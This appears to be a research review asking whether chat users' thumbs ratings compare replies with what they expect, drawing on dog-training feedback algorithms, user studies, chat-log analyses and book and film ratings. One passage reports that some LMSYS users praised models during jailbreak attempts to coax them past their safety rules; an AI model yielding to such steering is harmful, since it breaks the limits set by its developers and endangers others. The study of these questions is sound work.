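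Volunteer trainers mostly rewarded right moves and ignored wrong ones in 125 of 227 training sessions. They usually responded to both in 93 sessions, mostly punished in six and rarely responded at all in three. Loftin and colleagues had recruited some of them from dog-training groups, where rewarding without punishing is common. Most paid trainers on Amazon Mechanical Turk responded to both right and wrong moves.

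In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues compared two learning algorithms, I-SABL and SABL. In a study with human trainers, largely people with dog-training experience, I-SABL learned the right move for every position in 50% of sessions, and SABL did so in 23%. SABL was set to assume that trainers were equally likely to stay silent after a right move and a wrong one (μ+ = μ−), so it ignored silence. The researchers also tested both algorithms on simulated trainers, and I-SABL's lead grew as the difference between those two probabilities increased.

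I-SABL would be hard to use on chat ratings. The dog's trainers watched every move, so their silence was usually a choice, whereas a silent chat user may never have considered giving a rating. Among the 78 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had not used ChatGPT's feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them. I-SABL also needs many responses from each person to estimate their habits, and most chat users may not rate replies often enough.

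SABL would also go wrong if users judged replies against the model's usual level. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that it treats feedback as independent of the learner's current policy. With the reward-focused trainer above, one reward multiplies the odds that a move is right by 9, and one silence divides them by about 4.6, so two silences more than cancel a reward. If the trainer stops rewarding a move because the dog has mastered it, SABL will start to treat the move as wrong.

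### Do the findings about trainers apply to chat users?

The argument from trainers to chat users needs four premises:

1. Trainers compare an action with what the learner usually does.
2. They do so because of what they have seen the learner do, and not because someone asked them to teach it.
3. Chat users know how well the model usually answers prompts like theirs.
4. A click expresses the comparison between the reply and that usual level.

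The dog-training experiment remains the main evidence that trainers judge actions by comparison. Other research shows more broadly that teachers respond to a learner's performance. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) reports that people taught a robot differently depending on whether it made errors. In one of their studies, Loftin and colleagues found that trainers in 10 of 144 sessions began by mostly rewarding right moves and ended by punishing wrong ones as well. They suggest that these trainers may have been trying to protect what the dog had already learned. But in about 85% of sessions, trainers kept the same strategy throughout. People can also change how they teach without changing their standard for a good action.

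All the dog trainers had also seen the good dog's route, so they knew there was a better route than the detour. But a chat user seldom sees two replies to the same prompt, and someone who has seen only reply B may not realise the model could have given C.

Knox and colleagues' first Tetris experiment came closest to testing whether people make these comparisons even when nobody has asked them to teach. They told 27 students that the program was learning from their feedback, and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording of a program learning. The program actually learned from both groups. Both groups gave feedback about equally often, and the programs ended up playing about equally well. The researchers calculated that the data favoured no difference by more than four to one on each measure.

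This suggests people don't need to think of themselves as teachers to give similar feedback. But Knox and colleagues didn't test whether either group judged a move against the program's earlier play, so both groups may have used a fixed standard. The critics also believed they were watching a program learn, which gave them a reason to look for improvement. A chat user gets no such cue, because a click doesn't visibly change the next reply.

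Some chat users do want to improve the model, though. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 152 respondents who had written comments on replies why they wrote them, and the most common main reason was to contribute to AI development. These users may act more like trainers than the average user does. Cooper and Zafiroglu put this question only to commenters, so it is unclear whether people who only click a thumb have the same motive.

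Many chat users who click a thumb have had a chance to learn how good the model's replies usually are. About 72% of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents used ChatGPT at least weekly, and daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have clicked a thumb. But an advantage compares a reply with the model's average on the same prompt, and even a daily user may know only how good its replies are overall.

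This difference can reverse a click. Suppose a user expects a reply of quality 6 because that is the model's average across all prompts. On a hard prompt, where the model averages 3, it gives a reply of quality 4. The reply's advantage is +1, but it falls 2 points short of the user's expectation. On an easy prompt, where the model averages 9, it gives a reply of quality 8. The advantage is −1, but the reply beats the user's expectation by 2 points. At k = 1, the user gives the first reply a thumbs-down and the second a thumbs-up.

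Users who recognise a hard prompt can lower their expectations and make this mistake less often. To avoid it entirely, they would need to know where the model is weak, which is difficult to learn when each prompt is new and they see only one reply to it.

**Does a click express the comparison?** Often there is no click to interpret. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset in which only about 4% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback, though that figure counts written feedback, not clicks. In their interviews, when a reply fell short, people mostly reworded the request, started a new conversation, tried another model or fixed the answer themselves, so disappointment may leave no rating.

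A user who clicks once a month may do so only when a reply has solved or caused a serious problem. In that case, the rating depends more on what the task needed than on how good the model's replies usually are. If users who compare the model with its rivals respond by leaving, the clicks will under-represent them.

The argument therefore makes it plausible, at best, that k is above zero for frequent users on familiar kinds of prompts. It gives much weaker support to the claim that clicks equal advantages, because users would have to know an average that they have almost no way to observe.

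### Three hard cases

**A first-time user** has no experience of the model, so any expectation must come from elsewhere. Suppose that advertising leads someone to expect a quality of 8, that they judge entirely by expectation (k = 1), and that this first impression counts for as much as five replies. After n replies from the earlier version, which average 3.3, the expectation is:

expectation = (5 × 8 + n × 3.3) ÷ (5 + n)

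At the start, reply B scores 5 − 8 = −3. The user's click switches from thumbs-down to thumbs-up after nine replies. After 20 replies, the expectation has fallen to about 4.2 and B scores about +0.8. The model's policy has stayed the same, so the clicks changed because of what the user learned about the model.

**A correct refusal** may seem good to the developer and bad to the user, and the user's click can only reflect the user's view. Suppose someone asks for help getting into another person's email account and the model refuses. The developer might give the refusal a quality of 9 and the user might give it 1. With a fixed standard of 6, the score at k = 0 is then 1 − 6 = −5.

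At k = 1, the click depends on what the user is used to. Someone who knows that the model always refuses such requests expects a 1, so the refusal scores 0 and gets no click. Someone who got help from an earlier version might expect a 7, in which case the refusal scores −6. A model that starts refusing could therefore draw a burst of thumbs-down that fades as users get used to the refusals. The developer couldn't tell from the burst or its fading whether the refusals were right.

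**An error that the user cannot detect** does not affect the rating, whatever the value of k, because users can only rate the quality they perceive. Several of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees said they don't always check replies closely. One looks at the overall structure and called this "more of a gut check". In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 78% of respondents were confident that they could evaluate systems such as ChatGPT, but this does not show that they would catch a mistake. ChatGPT users could not change a rating after submitting it, so a user who found an error later could not withdraw the thumbs-up.

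Undetected errors can also make a fixed standard look like assimilation. Suppose a reply contains a hidden error and has a true quality of 2, but seems like an 8 to anyone who doesn't check it. Users of the earlier version distrust it and check half of its replies, so they perceive an average quality of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5. Users of the later version trust it and check only a tenth, so they perceive 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4. With a fixed standard of 6 and k = 0, the average scores are −1 and +1.4. The score rises by 2.4 points as the expectation rises by 3.8, so a developer who applied the formula without accounting for undetected errors would estimate k at about −0.6, although every user applied the same fixed standard.

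## What studies of chat users show about expectations and ratings

To measure k directly, researchers would show people the same reply, vary what they expect of the model, and count the thumbs. A literature search found no study that does this, and no click rates from before and after a model upgrade. The evidence it did find is indirect and comes from surveys taken after researchers changed what people expected of a chatbot, and from studies of complaints in chat logs and ratings of books and films.

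### Overselling and underselling a model

For *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. A landing page introduced the model with a name, a release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of participants saw an accurate page, another third saw the page of a better model from the same family (the oversold group), and the rest saw the page of a weaker one (the undersold group). Someone in the oversold group might therefore use GPT-3.5 believing it was GPT-5.

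Participants then used the model for three tasks: trying to reproduce a target picture, writing a message applying for a sales job, and making up funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Before and after the session, they rated how useful and easy to use the model was from 1 to 5, and how intelligent it seemed from 1 to 7. The averages before use were as follows.

| Landing page | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Perceived intelligence (1–7) |
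|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold and undersold groups differed reliably on both scales (p = 0.029 and p = 0.0009). Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from underselling, which lowered the average by 0.54 compared with an accurate description. Overselling raised it by only 0.13.

Morabito and colleagues attribute the gap in ratings to the landing page, but they describe participants completing the surveys before seeing the page. If that order were right, the page could not have caused the gap. Random assignment would rarely produce a gap in perceived intelligence this large by chance, so the description of the procedure is probably wrong, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

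After the session, the undersold group's ratings had risen and the oversold group's had fallen, so the gap narrowed but did not close. The quality of participants' finished work depended on the model they had actually used (standardised coefficient 0.44, p = 0.0006), while the description on the page had no detectable effect (0.14, p = 0.276).

Morabito and colleagues also tested what predicted the change in each person's ratings. Whether the model had met the person's expectations predicted it, with coefficients of 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence, as did a gain in confidence about working with the model (0.47 and 0.36). The quality of the finished work did not (−0.01 and 0.11). Each regression had a single predictor, so the squared coefficient is the share of variation it accounts for, which for met expectations is 22% for usefulness and 25% for intelligence.

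### Disappointment or ordinary learning?

The gap that remained after use fits assimilation, since people who expected more still gave higher ratings. With contrast, the undersold group would have given the highest ratings by the end. But the ratings changed in the direction of disappointment or pleasant surprise, which looks like contrast.

Ordinary learning can produce both patterns. Suppose everyone's experience of the model suggests an intelligence rating of 5.2, and people's final ratings give one third of the weight to their first impression and two thirds to their experience. The oversold group then drops from 5.46 to 5.29, the group with the accurate page from 5.33 to 5.24, and the undersold group rises from 4.79 to 5.06. The gap between the oversold and undersold groups shrinks from 0.67 to 0.22. Morabito and colleagues describe the same movements, including a slight fall in the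 accurately informed group. Anyone whose experience was better than their first impression has raised their rating, so met expectations will predict the change even though nobody has marked the model down for disappointing them.

Users can also reasonably let a first impression count when they rate a model's intelligence, because twenty minutes on three tasks is a small sample, and the model's name and reputation are evidence of what it can do elsewhere. They are much less relevant to whether a particular reply was good. A user could therefore show this kind of assimilation when rating a model and still apply a fixed standard when clicking thumbs-up on a reply.

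The oversold and undersold groups also used different mixes of models, because the best model in a family can't be oversold and the worst can't be undersold. Two thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in a family and the rest used the middle one, while two thirds of the undersold group used the best. This makes the remaining gap more striking, because the oversold group gave higher ratings to models that were weaker on average. However, some of the undersold group's rise may have come from using better models. Morabito and colleagues adjusted for the model people actually used in a further regression and still found that ratings moved more when the description was further from the truth. But they do not report the average ratings after use or a test of the remaining gap, so the size of that gap is unclear.

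The claim that quality made no difference to people's ratings is also uncertain. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated only weakly (0.301) with the average of three human raters, who agreed with one another about as weakly (0.298). Noise in a predictor pulls its coefficient towards zero, so the analysis could have missed a real effect of quality. The scores did detect differences between the models, so they weren't pure noise, but they covered only the work that participants chose to submit. Someone who got one funny phrase after 15 dull ones would have a high score and a good reason to think less of the model.

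### The nearest thing to a click

After each task, participants said whether the model had fallen short of their expectations (1), met them (2) or exceeded them (3). This rating is the study's closest equivalent to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because it has few options and follows a particular piece of work. Participants also had to explicitly compare the model with their expectations, which a user with k = 1 would do unprompted.

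| Task | Oversold | Accurate | Undersold | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.69 | 0.335 |
| Job message | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.26 | 0.933 |
| Funny phrases | 2.06 | 1.98 | 2.37 | 0.013 |

The undersold group was more pleasantly surprised than the others only by the funny phrases. If the landing page had set people's expectations for each task, that group should have been pleasantly surprised by all of them. Some of the difference on the phrases may be due to the group's stronger models, since better models wrote better phrases. The task mattered more than the page. All three groups found the pictures disappointing and the job messages better than expected, perhaps because one page of scores could not change their existing ideas about what a chatbot can do with pictures and letters.

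All participants did the tasks in the same order, so the funny phrases may stand out because they came last or were the most open-ended task. On that task, the oversold group also sent more and shorter messages, while the undersold group wrote longer ones and built more on the model's suggestions, so the two groups were reacting to different replies. The study covers a single session with paid participants, and it can't show whether a description's effect lasts for weeks.

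Morabito and colleagues conclude that anyone who collects user judgments, including ratings inside a product, should either hide the model's identity or measure what the user expected. This advice is sensible whether expectations raise or lower ratings. They also claim that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as the models, but their experiment doesn't show this. On Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard they discuss, users choose between replies from two unnamed models. Morabito and colleagues acknowledge that users may recognise a model by its style, but nobody in their study made such a comparison.

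### A toddler that books flights

An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues asked people to plan a trip with a travel chatbot that was secretly a human customer-support worker. They told some participants that the bot was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, and others that it was modelled on a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. The workers did not know which description a participant had seen. The main analysis covered 140 people, including a group that saw no description.

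Before the chat, participants who had seen a low-competence description of the bot expected a usability of 2.41 out of 5, and those who had seen a high-competence description expected 3.10. After the chat, the low-competence group rated its usability higher (4.02 against 3.58) and was more willing to keep using it (4.25 against 3.42). This is a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience against what they expected. Ordinary learning can't explain it, because if participants had taken a weighted average of their first impression and their experience, the group with higher expectations would still have given higher ratings.

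If the usability rating worked like the click score in the formula for k, the reversal would put k at (4.02 − 3.58) ÷ (3.10 − 2.41), or about 0.64. This figure is only an illustration, because participants rated a whole conversation, and one of the four questions was whether the system had met their requirements, which is close to asking whether it had met their expectations.

Expectations about warmth had a different effect. Participants who expected a warm bot were more willing to cooperate with it (4.23 against 3.85), which is consistent with assimilation, although their ratings of its warmth after the chat were not reliably higher. One user can therefore have a different k for different qualities of the same reply.

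The competence results may differ from those of Morabito and colleagues for several reasons. "Modelled after a toddler" is less of a factual claim about software than "GPT-3.5", so participants had less reason to hold on to it once they saw the bot at work. The human workers also far exceeded what a toddler could do. In a follow-up with 20 people per description, Khadpe and colleagues tried five levels of competence and found a substantial benefit only for the toddler. People may absorb a small gap between expectation and experience but react against a large one. If so, contrast may be weaker for an ordinary chatbot upgrade than the experiment suggests, because successive versions usually differ less than a toddler and a travel agent do.

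Expectations can also change the conversation itself. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* describes an experiment in which 300 people talked to a mental-health chatbot. The researchers told some of them that it was empathetic, others that it was manipulative and the rest that it had no motives. People's evaluations tended to match what they had heard when the chatbot ran on GPT-3, an early large language model, but not when it ran on ELIZA, a much older rule-based program. People who expected kindness wrote more positively, and GPT-3 became more positive in return. Their higher ratings may have accurately reflected better conversations, which would be compatible with k = 0.

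### What sets off complaints in real conversations

Large public collections of chat logs show what people react to when no researcher has asked for a rating, though nobody manipulated expectations in them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two of these collections in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. WildChat contains everyday requests from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats, and LMSYS contains chats from people trying out models on Chatbot Arena.

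Liu, Zhang and Choi read 109 conversations and labelled each message after the opening request. Praise was rare. Negative feedback was common, especially later in a conversation. In WildChat, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards contained some kind of feedback, partly because the researchers counted rephrased requests and requests for missing detail. A user who asks for labels on a chart may be content with the chart so far, and might well have given it a thumbs-up.

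The build-up of complaints could mean that users compare each reply with the ones before it, but the same pattern would appear if users' standards were fixed. People who get what they want tend to leave, so the conversations that reach a fifth turn are disproportionately those in which something is still missing.

For larger samples, Liu and colleagues used a language model to find the feedback, then checked whether refusals explained the complaints. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies in every group they examined, and were about as common before praise as before complaints. These results don't support the earlier worry that a newly cautious model would draw a burst of thumbs-down, but with so few refusals, they are a weak test of it. The automatic labels were also unreliable. When the language model sorted messages into praise, complaint or neither, it matched the human labels only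 55% of the time.

Some users praised the model to steer it rather than to judge its replies. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Users praised the model to encourage it to go further, much as Sophie's trainers steered with their hints. A thumbs click is less useful for steering because it has no visible effect on the next reply.

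### Could expectation be the signal that judges miss?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints help a model write a better reply. They had a stronger model rewrite the disappointing replies, sometimes with the user's complaint and sometimes from scratch. In LMSYS, a reward model (a program trained to predict how people would rate a reply) scored the version informed by the complaint higher in 48% of comparisons when given the complaint, but in only 19% without it. The changes users asked for were apparently not the ones the reward model scores highly in general.

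Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, criticize automated judges for missing improvements that come from user feedback. They damaged correct answers to 500 hard prompts in four ways, such as reversing a condition in a piece of code, and asked two models to repair them. The larger model repaired 95.6% of the answers when a simulated user explained the fault and 86.3% without the explanation. They also tested the models on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The larger model resolved 89% of these when given the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller model resolved 53% and 26%. But in the real cases where only the revision made with the complaint succeeded, a language model acting as judge preferred that revision only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

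Expectation can't explain the result with damaged answers, since the faults were real and no human user was involved. In one test on a smaller sample, the simulated user said only that the answer was wrong, which is roughly equivalent to a thumbs-down. The larger model's repair rate rose from 86.3% to 89.7%, and the smaller model's from 49.2% to 59.5%. So a complaint can help a model repair its answer even without an explanation, at least when the complaint is always true. But if k is above zero, some real thumbs-down clicks will be on replies that have nothing wrong with them.

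Expectations could have more influence on the real complaints. Someone used to a thorough model might object that an answer leaves out error handling, while someone used to a weaker model would accept the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed praise and used a language model to remove complaints that would not apply to every future user with the same question. Only 47.9% of the feedback passed that filter. It would remove many complaints about taste, but probably not one about missing error handling, which sounds like good advice for anyone.

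Their test on real complaints also can't separate a true fault from an unmet expectation, because it scores a revision by whether it addressed the complaint. A model that has read the complaint will usually score better whether or not the complaint was fair. The automated scores agreed only weakly with a human annotator on the real complaints (kappa 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on the damaged answers.

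Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that feedback contains information missing from the models. A user's expectations would fit that description, since a judge reading the conversation can't see them. So would the user's unstated purpose, or a fact the user knows. The last two explanations are simpler, and the study gives no reason to prefer expectation over them.

### Ratings of chatbots that improve

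If users compared every reply with the current model's average, the differences would average to zero, so a chatbot's average score would stay flat however much the chatbot improved. Records from deployed chatbots can test this extreme case, although none of them covers thumbs ratings from both before and after an upgrade.

Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition between university teams, let the public talk to chatbots through Alexa and rate each conversation from 1 to 5. *Gunrock 2.0*, a 2020 paper on one of the entries, reports that the bot's seven-day average rating rose from 3.60 to 3.75 over two months, and attributes the rise to the team's improvements. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports that the 2018 chatbots began with a higher average rating than the 2017 chatbots had reached by the end of their semifinals.

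These rises are evidence against full comparison with an up-to-date average (k = 1), but they are compatible with a smaller k, such as 0.5, or with expectations that lag behind. They would also be compatible with k = 1 if most raters were new to the chatbots and brought their expectations from elsewhere. The organisers of the 2018 competition warn that users' baseline and expectations had changed between the two years. Rising expectations would mean that the chatbots improved more than their ratings show if users judged by contrast, and less if they judged by assimilation.

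Meta collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it put online in 2022 in a small and a large version. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that users liked 3.41% of the small model's messages and 4.0% of the large one's. The complaint categories add up to dislikes on 3.16% and 2.99% of messages, respectively. The larger model did slightly better on both measures, but the two versions were available at the same time, and the first users, who came through an advertising campaign, had little chance to get used to either.

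Meta's researchers also asked paid workers to judge messages that users of the small model had rated. The workers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. They did not share the users' history with the chatbot, so their agreement suggests that most ratings reflected something an outsider could see in the message. The remaining disagreements could reflect expectations, but careless clicks and differences in taste would also produce them.

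### Prize-winning books and predicted films

Consumer ratings offer longer records and clearer changes in expectation. Kovács and Sharkey (2014), in *The Paradox of Publicity*, compared Goodreads reviews of 32 books that had won a major literary prize with reviews of 32 that had only been shortlisted. In the two years after the award, the winners' average rating fell by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, according to Dawn's *The price of popularity*, while the shortlisted books' average didn't change. A prize doesn't change a book's text, so the fall looks like a contrast effect, in which readers rated the winners lower because the prize had raised their expectations.

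But the prize also changed who read the book. Kovács and Sharkey used each reader's past ratings of similar books to predict what that reader would think of this one. Before the award, the predictions for winners and runners-up were equal. Afterwards they were lower for the winners, which had attracted readers who didn't usually like that sort of book. Sharkey told Chicago Booth Review (2014) that the negative effect of a prize vanished once she and Kovács accounted for changing tastes and the rise in popularity.

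That leaves little for expectation to explain, although the adjustment for popularity may have removed some of its effect. Popular books get more hype, so a statistical model could attribute the fall to popularity when disappointed readers caused it. The change of audience is the more useful warning for chatbots, because a heavily advertised new model will attract people with different tasks and tastes, and its thumbs-up rate could fall even if every user's k is zero.

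A study of the film site MovieLens recorded expectations directly, by having users predict how much they would like a film and then rate it after watching. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports that each extra point of expected quality went with 1.007 extra points in the eventual rating. People who know their own taste will predict well, and accurate predictions alone would give a figure of 1, so the result doesn't show that expectations raise ratings one for one.

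The MovieLens figure can't determine k without a separate measure of quality. If a film's real quality to the viewer rises by b points for each extra point of expectation, the rating should rise by b − k, and the figure implies that b − k is about 1. If people's predictions were perfectly calibrated (b = 1), k would be about zero. If their predictions were too extreme and b was 0.8, k would be about −0.2, which is assimilation. If their predictions were too timid and b was 1.3, k would be about 0.3, which is contrast.

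### Expectation may decide who clicks

Expectation can also affect whether someone leaves a rating at all. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026), a paper on review prompts, cites earlier research finding that people are more likely to post a review when their experience differs more from what they expected. It also cites a comparison across four large retailers that is relevant to thumbs clicks, most of which are unprompted. Ratings that customers gave after an email request were up to half a star higher than unprompted ratings, and they stayed stable while the unprompted ones gradually fell.

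If users click only when a reply surprises them, a fixed standard could look fully relative. Suppose chat users choose between thumbs-up and thumbs-down by a fixed standard of 6, but click only when a reply is more than 2 points better or worse than they expected. Users of the earlier version, who expect 3.3, don't rate replies A and B and give C a thumbs-up. Users of the later version, who expect 7.1, give A and B a thumbs-down and don't rate C, which at 9 is only 1.9 points above what they expected. The same three replies produced the same record at k = 1 with thresholds of ±2.

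The two explanations predict different ratings if people click more readily. With a threshold of 1.5 points instead of 2, users of the earlier version also react to B, which beats their expectation by 1.7. They would give it a thumbs-up at k = 1, but a thumbs-down if expectation affects only whether they click, because 5 is still below 6.

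## Treating a thumbs-up as a label of the right reply

A developer who reads clicks as optimality labels uses them only to judge whether a reply was the right one to give. The best-known algorithm built on this reading is from *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013). The program learns to play a game from its score while a person watches and sometimes labels a move "right" or "wrong". It uses these labels to estimate which moves the person thinks are best.

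MacGlashan and colleagues use "policy shaping" for the animal trainers' strategy of praising a flawed action only while it is an improvement, which they note is unrelated to the algorithm. Here, Policy Shaping with capitals means the algorithm, which cannot handle feedback from a trainer who uses that strategy.

### From labels to a policy

The algorithm needs an estimate of the probability that a label is correct, which Griffith and colleagues call C (unrelated to reply C in the earlier example). C is 1 for a trainer who never errs and 0.5 for one who labels at random.

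Suppose an action has p positive labels and n negative ones. If the action is right, the probability of that set of labels is proportional to C^p × (1 − C)^n. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to (1 − C)^p × C^n. The algorithm starts by giving the two possibilities equal odds, so Bayes' rule leads to:

P(action is right) = C^D ÷ (C^D + (1 − C)^D), where D = p − n

At C = 0.8, each extra positive label multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. One positive label gives a probability of 80%, two give 94%, and one negative label gives 20%. Only the difference between the counts matters, so 11 positive and 9 negative labels have the same effect as two positive labels alone.

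The program then combines this probability with what it has learned from the score. For each move it keeps a range of plausible values. It draws from these ranges many times and counts how often each move comes out best, which gives a second probability for each move. It multiplies the two probabilities, rescales the products to add up to 1, and uses them to pick its next move.

For example, suppose the program's own policy gives replies A, B and C the same probabilities as the later version (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6). If A has D = −2 and B and C have D = +2, the products are about 0.006, 0.282 and 0.565, which rescale to probabilities of 1%, 33% and 66%. The labels have almost eliminated A, but B is still half as likely as C because both have the same labels.

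Griffith and colleagues tested Policy Shaping with a simulated teacher on Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher labelled every move correctly, the labels improved the Pac-Man results by 0.77 of the maximum possible score, compared with 0.58 for the best of three methods that convert labels into rewards. With labels on half the moves and C = 0.8, Policy Shaping did worse than the best of those methods on Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25) but better on Frogger (0.22 against 0.09).

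Zhang and colleagues classify Policy Shaping as a method that treats feedback as reward, but Griffith and colleagues reject that description. In Policy Shaping, more positive labels raise the estimated probability that an action is right without raising the action's value. A reply with a hundred net thumbs-up therefore need not be better than one with five.

### How old thumbs-up outvote new thumbs-down

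The formula assumes that the target is fixed, so an action that is right today was also right last month. It also assumes that errors are independent, so one wrong label doesn't make another more likely, and that C is the same for every label.

Griffith and colleagues assume that the person knows the right answer and that noise corrupts some of the labels. They acknowledge that a constant C may not be good enough for real people. Cederborg and colleagues, who set C to 0.7 for their Pac-Man volunteers, concede that someone who misjudges a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

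Clicks that depend on expectation can break these assumptions. Suppose users judge mainly by what they are used to, with some slips. Reply B gets ten clicks from users of the earlier version and ten from users of the later one, and the developer sets C to 0.8:

| Clicks on reply B | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | D | Probability that B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 8 | 2 | +6 | 0.9998 |
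| Later version | 3 | 7 | −4 | 0.004 |
| Both versions pooled | 11 | 9 | +2 | 0.94 |

Reply C was the right reply throughout, but the pooled clicks make B look almost certainly right, even though most current users reject B.

Chance is a poor explanation for the eight early thumbs-up. If B is wrong and each user errs independently 20% of the time, eight or more thumbs-up out of ten will occur about once in 13,000 tries. Most of these users gave B the same "wrong" label because it was better than what they were used to. Unlike random errors, errors that lean one way add up as clicks accumulate. A hundred clicks from the earlier version at the same rate would give D = +60, and the formula would leave practically no doubt that B was right.

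Checking the labels' overall accuracy might not reveal the problem. Suppose users of the earlier version rate every reply exactly according to its advantage. Their labels are right for A (70% of replies) and C (10%), but wrong for B (20%). The labels are therefore 80% accurate, as the developer assumed, but every error is on B.

The pooled record of 11 thumbs-up out of 20 is a warning that neither explanation fits. At C = 0.8, a right reply should get about 16 thumbs-up and a wrong one about four. A right reply would get 11 or fewer with a probability of about 1%, and a wrong one would get 11 or more with a probability of less than 0.1%. The formula still gives high confidence that the reply is right because it only compares the two explanations with each other.

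New clicks could eventually bring D back to zero, but B would need one and a half times as many new clicks as old ones, because ten clicks from the earlier version add 6 to D and ten from the later version subtract 4. If the developer trains the model to give B less often, B will collect new clicks more slowly. Until D reaches zero, any training on the pooled labels will pull the model back towards B.

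In the reviews of *Policy Shaping* for NIPS (a machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS), an anonymous reviewer raised a similar problem before the algorithm was published. To teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, then only for pulling it. The reviewer asked how the algorithm would handle a trainer who deliberately stops rewarding the earlier steps. Griffith and colleagues replied that the labels guide the program's exploration, and that when the labels stop, what the program learns from the game's score takes over. That answer doesn't cover a chatbot trained only on clicks, because it has no score to correct it.

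### Replies that almost never repeat

Policy Shaping keeps a separate count for every action in every situation, which is practical for Pac-Man on a grid of 25 squares. A language model rarely gives the same reply twice, so most replies would have one label or none. The developer needs a way to apply each label to similar replies.

One solution is to train a neural network on the labels. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, does this for tasks with too many situations to keep a separate count for each. The method treats the labels as noisy evidence of whether an action is truly right, which can't be observed directly. In simulations, it did as well as or better than the alternatives on average. But it assumes that whether an action is right stays fixed, so it doesn't by itself allow for users whose expectations change.

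*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a simpler approach for a chat model in public use. The developers trained a classifier to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up. They used its predictions for rejection sampling, which means generating several replies and training on the most promising. They tried classifiers for many kinds of user behaviour, but kept only this one and another that predicts whether the user will continue the conversation.

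The classifier takes the conversation and the reply as its inputs. If it were trained on clicks from both versions of the model, it would predict a thumbs-up for replies like B about 55% of the time (11 out of 20). Policy Shaping's figure is much higher, at 94%, because its formula estimates the probability that the reply is right, while the classifier estimates how often users click thumbs-up. The stale clicks still inflate the classifier's estimate, since current users give B a thumbs-up only 30% of the time. A developer who kept every reply with a score above 50% would keep B, while one who kept only the best of several candidates would drop it whenever a reply like C was among them.

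Developers can also skip the classifier and fine-tune the model on liked replies to make it more likely to produce them. The table below shows what would happen if users rated every reply exactly according to its advantage and fine-tuning made the model copy the liked replies in their original proportions.

| Model before fine-tuning | Source of liked replies | Mix after fine-tuning | Average quality before | Average quality after |
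|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | ⅔ B, ⅓ C | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Later version | Earlier version | ⅔ B, ⅓ C | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| Later version | Later version | All C | 7.1 | 9 |

Training on the same liked replies greatly improves the earlier version of the model but makes the later version worse. Clicks that follow the advantage can therefore be useful training data when they are recent, even if the developer mistakes them for labels of the right reply. The harm comes from training on them after the model has changed.

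*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) presents a related method that also uses unfavourable feedback. The model learns to write a reply that fits a given piece of feedback, and the developers then ask it for replies that would earn praise. They collect fresh feedback on the new replies in each round. Without it, a model trained on old clicks would learn that replies like B earn praise.

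### A model that learned from its users every night

Some models reportedly improve and then decay while learning from users, and stale labels might seem to be the cause. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this pattern in small language models that worked through 30 tasks a day. Each night, the model trained on the attempts a judge had accepted and on recent examples from earlier nights. Most experiments used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model tries to buy what a simulated user has asked for.

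In one experiment, the judge, a separate program that read the user's reactions, mistook polite farewells for approval. One user warmly thanked the model for trying, though it had bought nothing for them, and the judge gave that reaction the top score. Three of the five runs collapsed after the first night and never recovered. In those three runs, at least 96% of the attempts the model learned from were failures.

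Changing expectations can't explain the collapse, because the simulated users reacted according to the outcome and an assigned personality, with no memory of how well the model usually did. The experiment is therefore not evidence of stale labels, but it does show the harm that errors in a consistent direction can cause. Polite users and users who praise a mediocre reply because they are used to worse both repeatedly mislabel the same kind of reply.

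Early errors were especially damaging. Of the 20 runs that used some version of this judge, seven trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or less out of 100. The model had so few examples that night that one failure could be most of what it learned. A new chatbot with few clicks might have the same problem, although Kongsilp used much smaller models than those behind the main chatbots and trained them every night.

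### Good enough or best?

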